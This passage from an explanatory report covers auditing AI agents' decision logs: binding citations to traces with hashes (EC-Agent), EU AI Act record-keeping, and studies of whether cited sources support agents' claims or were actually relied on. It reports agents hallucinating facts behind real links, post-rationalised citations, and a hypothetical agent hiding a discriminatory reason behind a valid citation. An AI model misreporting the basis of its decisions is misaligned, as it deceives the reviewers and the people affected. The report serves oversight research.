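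Luna also drew conclusions that rows of the table could not support. Some rows link a label to the user's request, but the packets in this experiment did not contain its text. In ten cases with the original labels and the table, Luna still gave a definite answer about whether the value appeared in the request. Sonnet did this once.

A simple program made no errors. It received the same packets as the readers, searched the earlier records for the value, looked up the cited labels in the table if there was one, and kept the overlap. If the packet didn't settle the question, it abstained. We should expect a perfect score, because the program applies the same rule that produced the reference answers, but the score is still a good reason not to give this job to a language model. Looking up a label is a database operation, and a reviewer can save the model, or a person, for questions that need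 judgement.

Even with a complete table, the program named at least one cited record in 24 of the 64 cases, found an empty set in 22 and reported a missing Basis field in 18. In those 18 cases, more than a quarter of the total, the agents hadn't filled in the field as instructed, so there was no citation to trace.

The experiment is small, with 13 tasks in one simulated bank, and each reader answered each packet only once. Luna had also scored below the researchers' pass mark in an earlier qualifying test. Yun and colleagues removed the tables on purpose, so their figures don't measure how many companies' logs lack one.

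### A valid citation beside a valid trace

The bindings in the bank experiment point to a whole tool result or to one item in a list. If act-01.result were a 34-page audit report, the table would point a reviewer to the report but not to a specific page. The rows also have no hash, so someone could edit them later without detection.

*Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems. It starts from the possibility that a citation and a trace can each pass every check and still not belong together.

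Suppose the buyer's agent looks up Northmere in March, when the register lists it as active, and again in September, when the register lists it as in liquidation. In September the agent still approves a new order, giving the reason "Northmere is an active company". A person or a faulty export program then attaches the March citation to the September log. A reviewer can confirm that the citation points to a real register entry containing the quoted words, and that the September trace is a complete sequence of calls in the right order. Neither check compares the citation with the trace, so neither reveals that the agent received different evidence in September.

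The system that Hu and colleagues built, EC-Agent, ties the pieces together in five steps:

1. The software saves every event up to and including the answer, in order, and computes a hash of the whole sequence.
2. For each claim, it records the event and field that contain the claim, the characters at which the claim starts and ends, and a hash of its text. "Northmere is an active company" might run from character 212 up to, but not including, character 242 of the answer.
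3. For each cited passage, it records the document, the position of the passage, the exact quotation and a hash of the text.
4. It records which version of the source the agent received and whether the agent had permission to see it.
5. It joins these items and computes one more hash from the result.

In symbols, the last step is

$$D_{\text{joint}} = \text{SHA256}\big(\delta \,\|\, D_{\text{exec}} \,\|\, h_c \,\|\, \rho_c \,\|\, H_R \,\|\, H_m\big).$$

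SHA256 is a standard hash function, and $\|$ again joins pieces of text. $D_{\text{exec}}$ is the hash of the events, $h_c$ is the hash of the claim, $\rho_c$ is the claim's position, $H_R$ is the hash of the list of passages, and $H_m$ is the hash of a file that identifies the run and its sources. The fixed text $\delta$ distinguishes these hashes from those that other programs compute for other purposes.

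To check a citation, a second program extracts the claim from the saved answer at the recorded position, extracts the passage from the saved source, and recomputes all the hashes. If somebody has moved the March citation into the September log, the events no longer match $D_{\text{exec}}$. Replacing $D_{\text{exec}}$ with September's hash would change $D_{\text{joint}}$.

### Detecting 1,275 of 1,280 substitutions

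Hu and colleagues tested EC-Agent with ten kinds of substitution, 128 attempts of each. Each time, they started from a valid record, swapped a claim, passage, source version or whole run, and left everything else unchanged. EC-Agent detected 1,275 of the 1,280 substitutions and wrongly rejected about 0.3% of valid records. The five misses, each from a different kind of substitution, are surprising because any change to the input should change a hash.

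The comparison with simpler logs is more informative than the total. The table gives the share of substitutions that each kind of log exposed.

| What the log keeps | Claim swapped | Passage swapped | Run swapped | Source version swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations only | 11% | 71% | 2% | 64% |
| Trace only | 3% | 2% | 58% | 9% |
| Citations and trace, stored separately | 18% | 73% | 63% | 69% |
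| Citations and trace with a shared run number | 23% | 76% | 95% | 71% |
| Joint record (EC-Agent) | 99% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

Adding a run number to both files, which many developers would probably think of, works well against swapped runs but exposes fewer than a quarter of swapped claims. It only shows that a citation and an answer come from the same run. The Northmere log contains claims about the register, the second plant and the quality controls, all from one run. The recorded position of each claim shows which citation belongs to it, which a run number can't do.

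When the researchers removed one check at a time, detection of the matching kind of tampering fell to between 2% and 6% and the other detection rates did not change, so none of the checks is redundant. In a separate test with documents that changed over time, the full system rejected 189 of 190 citations to outdated versions.

A joint record takes up about 1.9 kilobytes and adds 17% to the trace's storage. Creating and checking it takes less than a millisecond.

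### Trusting the recorder

All of this assumes that the software recorded the run accurately, as Hu and colleagues state. EC-Agent computes its hashes after the agent has answered, from the events the software has saved by then. If the software left out a failed download or stored a false result, the hashes will still match the false history.

Another weakness is that the formula contains no secret key, so anyone can compute the hash. Hu and colleagues call their joint records "receipts", but the hash is not a signature. A person who can replace the whole bundle, including its hashes, can therefore produce a false version that passes every check. To detect this, a company has to keep a copy of the hashes where that person can't change them, or sign them as the systems of Basu and Maxwell sign tool calls. Hu and colleagues mention signed logs that only accept additions, and hardware that verifies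 the software running on it, as possible extensions.

Even when the joint record is valid, the passage may not support the claim, so support needs a separate check. In one test, 94% of the unsupported pairs of claim and passage had valid records.

### What the log has to keep

Yun and colleagues recommend most of what is in the first four rows of the list below, and the rest follows from EC-Agent's design and its reliance on a trusted recorder.

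| The log keeps | What a reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|
| Every tool call and its full result, in order | Work out what the agent had received before it decided |
| The user's request, separate from other text | Tell the user's words from a document that imitates them |
| The agent's account, marked as the model's writing | See which labels the agent cited |
| The table of labels and records for that run | Find the record that a label names |
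| The position of each claim in the answer | Match each citation to its sentence |
| The position and exact text of each cited passage | Find page 12 in a 34-page result |
| The version of each source and the agent's permission to see it | Notice that a source has changed since the decision |
| Hashes, with a signed or separate copy | Notice later changes to any of the above |

A log needs to state the unit it uses for positions. EC-Agent counts positions in characters but computes its hashes from bytes, the units in which computers store text. In the usual encoding, "£" is one character but two bytes, so a program that counted positions in bytes would look one place too early for everything after the "£" in "£40,000" and report a mismatch in a sound log.

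The software has to record the table while the agent is running. If it doesn't, the citation remains unverified, however obvious the intended record seems. Even if it does, the table can be lost when somebody exports a shorter version of the log for a reviewer or a court. Yun and colleagues recommend that such exports mark any omitted fields. Otherwise, a reviewer can't tell whether the agent cited nothing or the export program dropped the citations.

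Reviewers should also note which version of the evidence they used. The same wording in Sonnet's answer in rcase-001 was a guess with one packet and a supported finding with the other.

### The W3C PROV model

In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, published PROV-DM, a standard data model for recording *provenance*, the history of how something came about. Yun and colleagues summarise the model as describing entities, activities, agents and the relations between them.

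In the Northmere example, the register entry and the decision log are entities, and the search that produced the entry is an activity. "Agent" is broader in PROV than in AI and means anyone or anything responsible for an activity, so both the AI agent and the company that runs it would qualify. Relations connect these items. The search *generated* the register entry, and the writing of the log *used* it.

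A developer could write a binding in this vocabulary by recording the citation in-3 and the register entry as two entities with a link between them. The developer has to decide how fine the links should be, because PROV doesn't specify this. A record stating that the whole decision log derives from the whole audit report is valid PROV, but it wouldn't help anyone trace the sentence about quality controls. Hu and colleagues class PROV with systems that track the history of documents and workflows, and present their own link from a claim to a passage as a finer unit. PROV also has no means of protecting the history it describes, so hashes or signatures have to come from elsewhere.

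### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will require logs for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, but it does not expressly require bindings. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems must allow the "automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to monitoring the system after its sale, and to monitoring of its operation by the organisation that uses it. The degree of traceability must be "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system".

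The article does not mention citations, sources or an agent's reasons, so its wording allows two readings. A company could log the time and name of every tool call, discard the table of labels and argue that it had complied. A regulator could answer that, when an agent bases its decisions on documents, appropriate traceability includes knowing which documents.

Article 12 sets more specific requirements for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Their logs must contain at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. This is the closest the article comes to a binding, since it connects a result with the database used to produce it. However, the list does not expressly include the database record that matched.

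These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation of 8 July 2026, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, did not change Article 12 but set new dates for the high-risk rules, most of which were originally due to apply from August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

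The Northmere agent would probably fall outside the high-risk rules altogether, because the entry on credit in Annex III concerns people and not companies.

Technical standards may eventually supply the details. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European standard whose first part covers logging, went out for comment in May. Smith (2026) reports in *Two standards, one architecture* that an international standard on the same subject had reached its final draft by June, but neither standard was finished then.

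The Act also limits how soon companies may delete their logs. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use a high-risk system must keep the automatically generated logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 19, which activeMind.legal reproduces, sets the same minimum for companies that provide the systems. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change that period.

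Six months is a short time to keep records of a decision that somebody may challenge years later. A buyer might keep the decision log for Northmere with its contracts but delete the trace, including the table of labels, after six months. The log would still read "Northmere is an active company (in-3)", but nobody could find out what in-3 was. If a company can't keep everything, the table is among the easiest parts to keep. It contains only labels and addresses, so it takes little space and exposes little personal data. But an address is useful only if the company also keeps the record it leads to.

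## Does the source support the claim, and did the agent rely on it?

Once the table of labels shows that in-3 is the register entry for Northmere Fittings, a reviewer can read the entry. If it gives the company's status as "active", it supports the sentence "Northmere is an active company". But the agent might have written the same sentence even if the entry had said "in liquidation", in which case it did not rely on the entry.

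A reviewer can check whether a source supports a claim by reading both. The agent relied on the source if it would have written something different had the source's contents been different, and a reviewer can't determine that from the two texts alone.

### Working links and unsupported facts

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether web pages support the sentences that cite them. Agents running on 14 models wrote cited reports answering research questions. A program split each report into sentences, paired every sentence with its citations and downloaded the cited pages. Each pair was scored 0 or 1 on whether the link worked, whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence, and whether it supported the sentence's facts. A language model gave the second and third scores, and the researchers calibrated the support score by reviewing 50 to 100 of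 the model's judgements by hand.

The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Link works | Same topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

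For 12 of the 14 models, more than 94% of links worked. Among the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the share of supported facts ranged from 39% to 77%. Only one of GPT-5.4's links failed in 2,159 checks. Nearly all of its citations led to a page on the right topic, but fewer than half supported the sentence they were attached to.

The paper reports using 130 questions, but each model probably answered only 30. The share of questions for which each model produced a cited report is always a multiple of one thirtieth (83.3%, 16.7% and so on), and some of these percentages are impossible with 130 questions.

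### What counts as a failed citation

These failure rates are far higher than the 10.6% to 15.9% of citations that led to the wrong paper in OpenBioRQ. Part of the difference may come from the scoring. Onweller and colleagues give a support score of 0 if the page contradicts the facts, if it does not mention them, or if the judge is uncertain, so a score of 39% does not mean that 61% of the sentences misreport their sources. For example, "Northmere opened a second plant in March" would score 0 whether the cited article contradicted it or never mentioned the opening. A buyer would have reason to reconsider the decision in the first case, but only to look for another source in the second.

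The pairing rule matters too. If a citation stands at the end of a passage, the program applies it to all the preceding sentences in the passage that have no citation of their own. Take this constructed example:

> Northmere makes pipe fittings. It employs 140 people. It opened a second plant in March (newspaper article).

If the article reports only the opening, the program records one supported pair and two unsupported ones. That is fair if the agent meant the citation to cover all three sentences, but not if it meant it to cover only the last. Two agents that are equally careful with facts could get different scores because one uses fewer citations.

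The program also judges each citation separately, whereas ALCE joins the cited passages before it measures recall. If two pages each support half of a sentence, both citations would probably fail. The topic judge saw only 5,000 characters of each page, and the paper does not state whether the support judge saw more. If the support judge had the same limit, any fact beyond that point would have counted as absent.

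Most of these choices lower the scores and probably exaggerate the gap between working links and supported facts, though nobody has measured by how much.

### Support and the number of tool calls

To test whether agents cite better when they search more, Onweller and colleagues limited two models to between 2 and 150 tool calls.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, facts supported | Claude Opus 4.6, facts supported |
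|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The abstract describes this as a drop of about 42%, which is the average of a 62-percentage-point fall for GPT-5.4 and a 22-point fall for Claude Opus 4.6. The two results are too far apart for the average to represent either model well. As a share of its starting score, GPT-5.4 lost 79% and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 28%.

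Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload. In their explanation, a model with more text to combine still finds relevant pages but attaches facts to the wrong ones. The other two scores fit this explanation, since they stayed above 92% at every depth. But an agent that searches more may also write more detailed claims, or more sentences per citation, and the pairing rule would then lower its score even if it handled each fact as carefully as before.

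The samples also seem small. The paper does not give the number of citations behind each figure, but Claude Opus 4.6's scores at 50 calls (61.2% for support and 98.0% for links) match 30 and 48 out of 49. GPT-5.4 scored 47.7% in the main comparison, where frontier models made 73 to 211 tool calls, but never got above 38% in the depth test with 50 calls or more. The direction of the effect is believable because it appears in both models, but its size is uncertain. At the least, a reviewer shouldn't treat a long trace as a sign that the citations are sound.

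### Finding the agent that made the error

Many research systems divide the work among agents. Typically a searcher summarises web pages, a researcher writes notes from the summaries, and a coordinating agent, or *orchestrator*, writes the final report from the notes. Comparing the report with the web pages can reveal an unsupported sentence, but not which agent introduced the error.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, test each agent against the text it received. They assume that this text is correct, so an agent is at fault only for errors it adds itself. A language model works through four steps for each sentence:

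1. It looks for all the passages in the agent's input that support the sentence. If they do not fully support it even when combined, the error is a *hallucination*.
2. It sets aside the passages that have no citation. If the others no longer support the sentence, the error is *uncited input reliance*.
3. It looks for the sentence's own citations. If there are none, the error is *uncited output*.
4. It keeps only the passages whose citations the sentence repeats. If these no longer support the sentence, the error is *insufficient citations*. Otherwise the sentence passes.

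In one report, an orchestrator wrote that Berkshire Hathaway expected to keep most of its major holdings regardless of their price. The researcher's note had cited the company's 1992 letter to shareholders, but the orchestrator left the citation out (uncited output). In another case, a researcher wrote that PwC's planned $1 billion investment in AI was about 0.5% of its annual fee income. The press release it cited gives the investment but not the percentage, which came from other documents in the researcher's input (insufficient citations).

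In a sentence about Japanese consumers, the orchestrator cited a web article for two points that appeared nowhere in its input, so the test recorded a hallucination. The article does discuss some of these points, and Hirsch and colleagues suggest that the model already contained this information. A check of the final report against the web page might have passed those points, although no other agent had given them to the orchestrator.

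The researchers traced errors back from unsupported sentences in the final report. They tested the orchestrator first and, if its sentence passed, tested the agent that had written the supporting passage. They applied this method to 20 research questions and three open-source systems. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors began with the orchestrator and 14.8% with the researcher agent. About 31% of all the errors in AI-Q's reports were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes.

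However, in a random sample of each agent's sentences, AI-Q's orchestrator made a mistake in 31% and its researcher in 71%. Most errors are still traced to the orchestrator, partly because it writes the final text, while many of the researcher's sentences never reach the report. The tracing method also stops at the first error it finds when working backwards, so if a researcher invents a fact and the orchestrator then drops the citation, the method counts only the orchestrator's error.

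Some invented facts pass through every later step uncorrected. A search tool wrote that a new office of the United States Space Force would feed tracking data into shared databases, though none of the pages it had summarised mentioned this. The researcher accurately repeated the tool's claim and added links to real articles about the office. The orchestrator accurately repeated the researcher's report, so the invented claim reached the reader with those links.

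To check the method, people classified 50 sentences from AI-Q by hand. The automatic labels matched theirs in 76% of cases (Cohen's kappa 0.62). The annotators also disagreed with each other on some sentences (kappa 0.71) before a third person settled the disputes. Small differences between error types therefore mean little. The 84.7% depends less on exact labels, because confusing two kinds of orchestrator error doesn't change which agent is responsible.

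The researchers then tried two repairs on AI-Q, separately, with 50 questions. One added an instruction telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information. The other replaced the researcher agent's notes with the original snippets from the pages they cited.

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% ± 3.9 | 87.6% ± 3.0 |
| With the instruction | 69.6% ± 3.2 | 91.0% ± 2.3 |
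| With original snippets | 69.7% ± 4.1 | 94.1% ± 2.0 |

The ranges are standard errors. If the runs are treated as independent, the five-point gain in recall is about as large as the uncertainty in the difference. All versions answered the same questions, so comparing them question by question might give a clearer result, but the paper does not report such a comparison. The fall in uncited output from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors is more direct evidence that the instruction worked.

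Despite its name, a finding of "uncited input reliance" shows only that the judge found an uncited passage that could justify the sentence, not that the model used it. The fact might have come from the model's training instead.

### The capital of Germany

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) explain the difference with an example. A model receives the question "What is the capital of Germany?" and two documents. Document 1 gives Berlin as the capital, and document 2 praises Berlin's nightlife. The model answers "Berlin" and cites both.

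The citation of document 2 is wrong, because a city's nightlife is not evidence that it is the capital. The citation of document 1 is correct, but the printed answer would be the same whether the model took it from the document or already knew it and then looked for a document that agreed. Wallat and colleagues call the second process *post-rationalisation*.

They define a citation as *faithful* if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected the statement. The label "grounded" in a decision log does not require that the document affected the statement, so a grounded citation can still be post-rationalised.

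Their experiment used Command R+, which Cohere had trained to answer from documents and cite them. The model first answered real search questions, using five Wikipedia passages for each. The researchers then took a short phrase that the model had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage and asked the question again. The added phrase is not evidence for the answer, so if the model cites that passage for it, the model is probably matching words.

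Among answers that repeated the original phrase, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time when the passage came from a random document, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but had not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

Later work sometimes misreads the 57%. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), for example, presents it as an upper figure for current citation systems in general, which answer from memory and add sources afterwards. The experiment tested one model and used passages designed to attract false citations, so it does not measure how often that model's ordinary citations are post-rationalised. The researchers who ran it acknowledge that their evidence is limited.

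### Planted words, with a control

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. The researchers then added four words from this answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, though the passage about Ledger was still there.

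The control measures how often the model would cite the altered passage without the planted words:

$$\text{attributable rate} = P(\text{cite} \mid \text{words planted}) - P(\text{cite} \mid \text{no words planted}).$$

For a retrieved passage that the model had not cited, the second term is zero, because without the planted words the input is identical to the original and the model always gives the same answer to the same input. Passages that the model had already cited for another sentence score 100% without the planted words if one counts a citation anywhere in the answer, because the researchers chose them for having been cited. Their score of 79% to 90% with the planted words therefore doesn't show that those words caused the citations. A fair count includes only citations attached to the same claim.

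When words were planted in uncited passages, the citation moved to them in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9% on a set based on other web text. Khan and Bhuyan summarise the Wikipedia results as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven, but the three sets together give 145 of 1,123, which is closer to one in eight.

These rates are much lower than the 57% for Command R+, and the control cannot explain the gap, since the control rate is zero for this kind of passage. The models and phrases differ, and the later study also counted answers that did not repeat the planted words. The required format may also matter, because Khan and Bhuyan allowed exactly one citation per sentence. The altered passage therefore had to displace the original, whereas Command R+ could add it to the list.

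They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model with *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for good results, in this case mainly for a correct final answer. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one, R-Search, did 3.0 percentage points worse on the web-text questions. This is unsurprising, since such a reward doesn't penalize an agent for citing the wrong passage when its answer is right. But the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about seven points or more, so an improvement of a third on a rate of 14% might have gone unnoticed. The agents also had to answer from five fixed passages instead of searching as they had in training.

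A moved citation may not show post-rationalisation. Khan and Bhuyan point out that the prompt told the model to answer only from the passages, and that after the planting, the altered passage did contain the words of the answer. The model may have been following instructions clumsily. It may also have taken the answer from the passage about Ledger and then cited the wrong passage, in which case it did rely on a source. The experiment shows only that a few matching words can move a citation, so a citation's position is weak evidence of where the answer came from.

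Some evidence from inside a model suggests that citing and answering are partly separate. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same question with a relevant and an irrelevant document, copied internal values from one run into the other, and measured which values changed the model's tendency to cite. When the question was about the capital of Uganda and the document was about Kampala, the model's decision whether to cite depended heavily on whether "Uganda" appeared in both. The internal values at the answer itself mattered less than the researchers expected. They conclude that a model's output alone cannot show whether it relied on a source. The study covers one small model and very short documents.

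### Removing or altering a document

A more direct test of reliance is to change the source and see whether the answer changes. This is difficult with an agent because a change early in a run can affect every later search. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, hold the rest of the run fixed. They saved complete transcripts of an agent on GPT-5.4 that had searched the web to answer everyday questions. For each test, they rebuilt the saved conversation, changed one thing about the retrieved documents and switched off live search. After a program confirmed that the rest of the transcript was unchanged, the model wrote only the final answer again.

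Selvam and Ghosh used this method to study how a model divides its citations between two pages that support the same fact. They changed the order of the pages, or rewrote one of them as plain prose or with headings and lists. The version with headings and lists received an average of 0.50 more citations per answer than the prose version, though both contained the same facts. In one example, where both pages stated that a passport must be valid for six months, the rewritten page received no citations as prose and three or four with headings and lists. The number of citations a source receives is therefore a poor measure of how much it contributed. The researchers state that they measured visible credit, not reliance.

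The same kind of replay would test reliance if one removed the document instead. *The Deterministic Horizon* gives a formula for the result. For a claim $c$ and a document $d$,

$$\text{score}(d, c) = P(c \mid d \text{ present}) - P(c \mid d \text{ removed}).$$

Estimating these probabilities takes repeated runs. When Selvam and Ghosh regenerated 120 answers from identical transcripts, the model changed whether it cited the page in 15% of them. If an auditor removes a document, reruns the agent once and gets a different answer, the difference may be due to chance.

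Suppose an auditor replays the Northmere run 20 times with the newspaper article and 20 times without it. The agent reports the second plant in 18 runs with the article and in 3 without it. The score is 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75, which is good evidence that the agent relied on the article. Removing a source is a poor test when another source supports the same claim. If the counts were 18 and 17, the score would be only 0.05, but the agent might still have used the article when it was there and an announcement on Northmere's website when it was not.

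An auditor can test whether an agent relied on the retrieved pages by altering them and running the agent again. For example, if the pages give March as the month of an opening, the auditor changes "March" to "May" wherever it refers to the opening, in every page. If the agent now writes "May", it took the month from the pages. If it still writes "March", it took the month from training or from a page that the auditor forgot to edit.

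In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) ran this test on six models with up to 14 billion parameters. They replaced a number in the retrieved passages, often a year, and asked the question again. When they changed the date of the first iPhone to 1967, one model repeated the false date. When they changed the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, the same model gave the true date, 1037, but still cited the passages. Depending on the model, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims with a clear result came from memory. The four larger models attached citations to at least 89% of the claims they made from memory.

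These rates depend on how far the false number is from the true one. For one model, the rate was 4.6% when the researchers moved dates by two to five years and 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. Rejecting an absurd date is sensible, so the smaller change is the better test. Careless editing also inflates the rate. An earlier version of the experiment left the true dates in the passages' titles, and correcting the titles cut most of the remeasured rates by about half or more. In about a quarter of its records, the largest model reported the false number but added that the source seemed to be wrong.

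Abbas and colleagues also report that software for checking support could not identify which claims came from the model's memory. Their main checker scored between 0.45 and 0.55, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They explain that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer, so the citation passes. This must be true of ordinary citations that support their claims, but it doesn't explain the results of this experiment, where the altered passages contradicted every claim from memory. A good checker should have noticed a mismatch such as 1037 versus 1866, so the low scores partly reflect weak checkers.

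*Why Neighborhoods Matter* (Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz, 2026) tests whether an agent relied on the evidence it cited by removing that evidence and running the agent again. The agent answered questions by exploring a *knowledge graph*, a network of people, places and things with labelled links. It got 19 of 25 questions right with the full graph, 9 without the items it had cited, and 21 without the same number of other items chosen at random, so the cited evidence clearly mattered. When the agent could use only the items it had originally cited, it got 17 right, and two stricter versions of the agent fell from 20 to 7 and from 18 to 6. Uncited items had helped too, perhaps by guiding the search. The test is small, but its random removals are a useful control that any auditor could copy.

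### Does an auditor need to know what the agent relied on?

A buyer who wants to know whether Northmere is active can read the register entry, and the company's status doesn't depend on how the agent arrived at its sentence. People post-rationalise too. A lawyer who already knows a rule may look up a case only to have something to cite, and that doesn't make the citation worse. Support is also much easier to check than reliance, because a reviewer needs only the claim and the text the agent received. Testing reliance requires a complete transcript, many runs and access to the same version of the model, which the developer may have withdrawn.

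Requiring reliance can lead to rejecting citations of good evidence. *The Deterministic Horizon* describes a regulatory compliance assistant whose citation of a paragraph counts as valid only if removing that paragraph changes the decision. If two paragraphs each forbid a transaction, removing either one leaves the decision unchanged. Both citations then fail the test, even though the decision is better supported than it would be with only one. An auditor could remove both paragraphs together, but would first have to know which sources duplicate each other.

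Reliance matters too, because support for one claim doesn't show what the agent will do next time. If the Northmere agent writes "active" regardless of the company's status in the register, a support check will find nothing wrong until a company in liquidation applies. Reliance also matters if a source turns out to be false. When a newspaper retracts an article, a company needs to know which of its agent's decisions depended on it. A search of the citations may turn up decisions that the article never affected and miss decisions that used it without citing it. The study of donated chatbot histories found that many claims match only search results that the chatbot did not cite.

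The people affected by a decision may have more reason than the company to care whether the agent relied on the source it cited. Suppose an agent rejects a supplier because its owner has a foreign-sounding name, but cites an overdue account that does exist and supports the stated reason. The supplier pays the account, applies again and is rejected on some other ground. Checking whether each citation supports the stated reason would never reveal the real cause, but a series of test applications that differ only in the owner's name might.

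An agent can rely on sources that support its claims without having looked at a fair selection of the evidence. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) points out that an agent's early findings affect what it searches for next and when it stops, so a report's conclusion can be misleading even when it cites every source correctly.

For most individual decisions, support is the better thing to check because it bears directly on whether the stated reasons hold, and a reviewer can check it years later if the company has kept the source text. A company should establish reliance before it lets an agent make such decisions repeatedly or tells someone that the log gives the real reasons. It can test reliance on copies of real records before deploying the agent, for example by changing the register entry from "active" to "in liquidation" in a sample of applications and counting how many the agent still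 approves.

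## When does a real source count as independently confirmed?

A newspaper article can be wrong even if an agent opened it, relied on it and reported it faithfully. A reviewer confirms the article's claim, not the source itself, and needs evidence that comes from neither the agent nor the article. Independence can be hard to establish, because a second article may have taken its facts from the first.

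Financial auditors and intelligence analysts dealt with this problem long before AI agents' logs existed. Both professions have rules for deciding how far to rely on a genuine document that nobody has confirmed, and neither discards it for that reason alone.

### What auditors ask of evidence

Auditors check whether a company's accounts give a fair picture of its finances. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of listed companies. Its standard on evidence is *AS 1105*, and the international counterpart of that standard is ISA 500. In February, New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB) reissued ISA 500 with small local changes as *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 500, Audit Evidence* (2026).

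Both standards require evidence that is *sufficient* and *appropriate*. Sufficiency is a matter of quantity. An auditor needs more evidence when the risk of a serious error is higher, and less when the evidence is better. But according to the PCAOB, more evidence of the same type "cannot compensate for the poor quality of that evidence". (ISA 500 has the milder "may not compensate".)

Appropriateness is the quality of evidence, meaning its relevance and reliability. Relevance depends on the error the auditor is looking for. An auditor who suspects that a company has overstated its debts can examine the debts it has recorded. If the auditor suspects that the company has hidden debts, those records won't show them, so ISA 500 suggests looking at unpaid invoices, suppliers' statements and later payments instead.

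One such claim in the Northmere log is "no overdue accounts (company register)". Rereading the register entry would show whether the agent misreported it. But if the register doesn't record trade debts, rereading it couldn't reveal an overdue invoice. A reviewer would have to check a source that would show one, such as the books of Northmere's suppliers.

The reliability of evidence depends on where it comes from and how the auditor got it. Both standards give general rules that apply fairly well to logs.

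| Evidence is usually more reliable when | Example for the Northmere log |
|---|---|
| It comes from a knowledgeable source independent of the company | A council inspector's record of the second plant, compared with Northmere's website |
| The auditor obtains it directly | The reviewer's own search of the register, compared with the copy in the log |
| It is an original document | The audit report as the auditors issued it, compared with text that a tool extracted from a scan |
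| The organisation has good controls over it, if it is internal | A trace with signed receipts, compared with a file that the agent can edit |

These rules have exceptions. ISA 500 warns that an independent source may simply not know the answer.

Two other rules in AS 1105 fit agents' logs closely. The first is that asking a company's staff is never enough by itself to support a conclusion, and a reviewer who asks an agent whether it read page 12 is in an even weaker position. The second is that when a company gives its auditor electronic information it received from outside, the auditor has to find out where the information came from and how the company handled it, and then test either whether the company changed it or the controls that should prevent changes. A register entry saved in a buyer's trace is this kind of information, because it began outside and then passed through the buyer's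 software. This second rule is new and applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, according to *PCAOB publishes guidance related to audit evidence amendments* (2025), a notice from the WICPA, Wisconsin's institute of accountants.

When two pieces of evidence conflict, both standards require the auditor to do whatever further work is needed to resolve the conflict.

Sometimes no second source exists. ISA 500 gives the example of an inflation rate, which may be available only from a central bank or government. If the source is credible, the auditor may need to do little more than check the figure against the source's own website. Northmere's legal status is similar. The company's status is whatever the register records, and anyone else who reports it has probably looked it up there. A grounded citation to the current entry is about the best evidence available for that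 claim, even though the claim can't be independently confirmed in the strict sense.

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) is revising its international standard ISA 500. On 5 August, the IAASB (2026) published a draft with a new definition of audit evidence and stronger requirements for judging relevance and reliability. Comments close on 15 December 2026. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) targets the last quarter of 2027 for the final version.

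### Asking somebody outside, and what to do about silence

Auditors often ask a company's bank or customers in writing to confirm a balance. The PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023) sets the rules for these requests in audits of financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. ISA 505 also sets rules for them, and New Zealand reissued it as the XRB's *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 505, External Confirmations* (2026).

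Suppose a reviewer wants to confirm that Northmere has no overdue accounts. An auditor's procedure would run roughly like this:

1. Choose someone who knows the answer and has no reason to shade it. A steel merchant that sells to Northmere would do, but a firm with the same owner would not.
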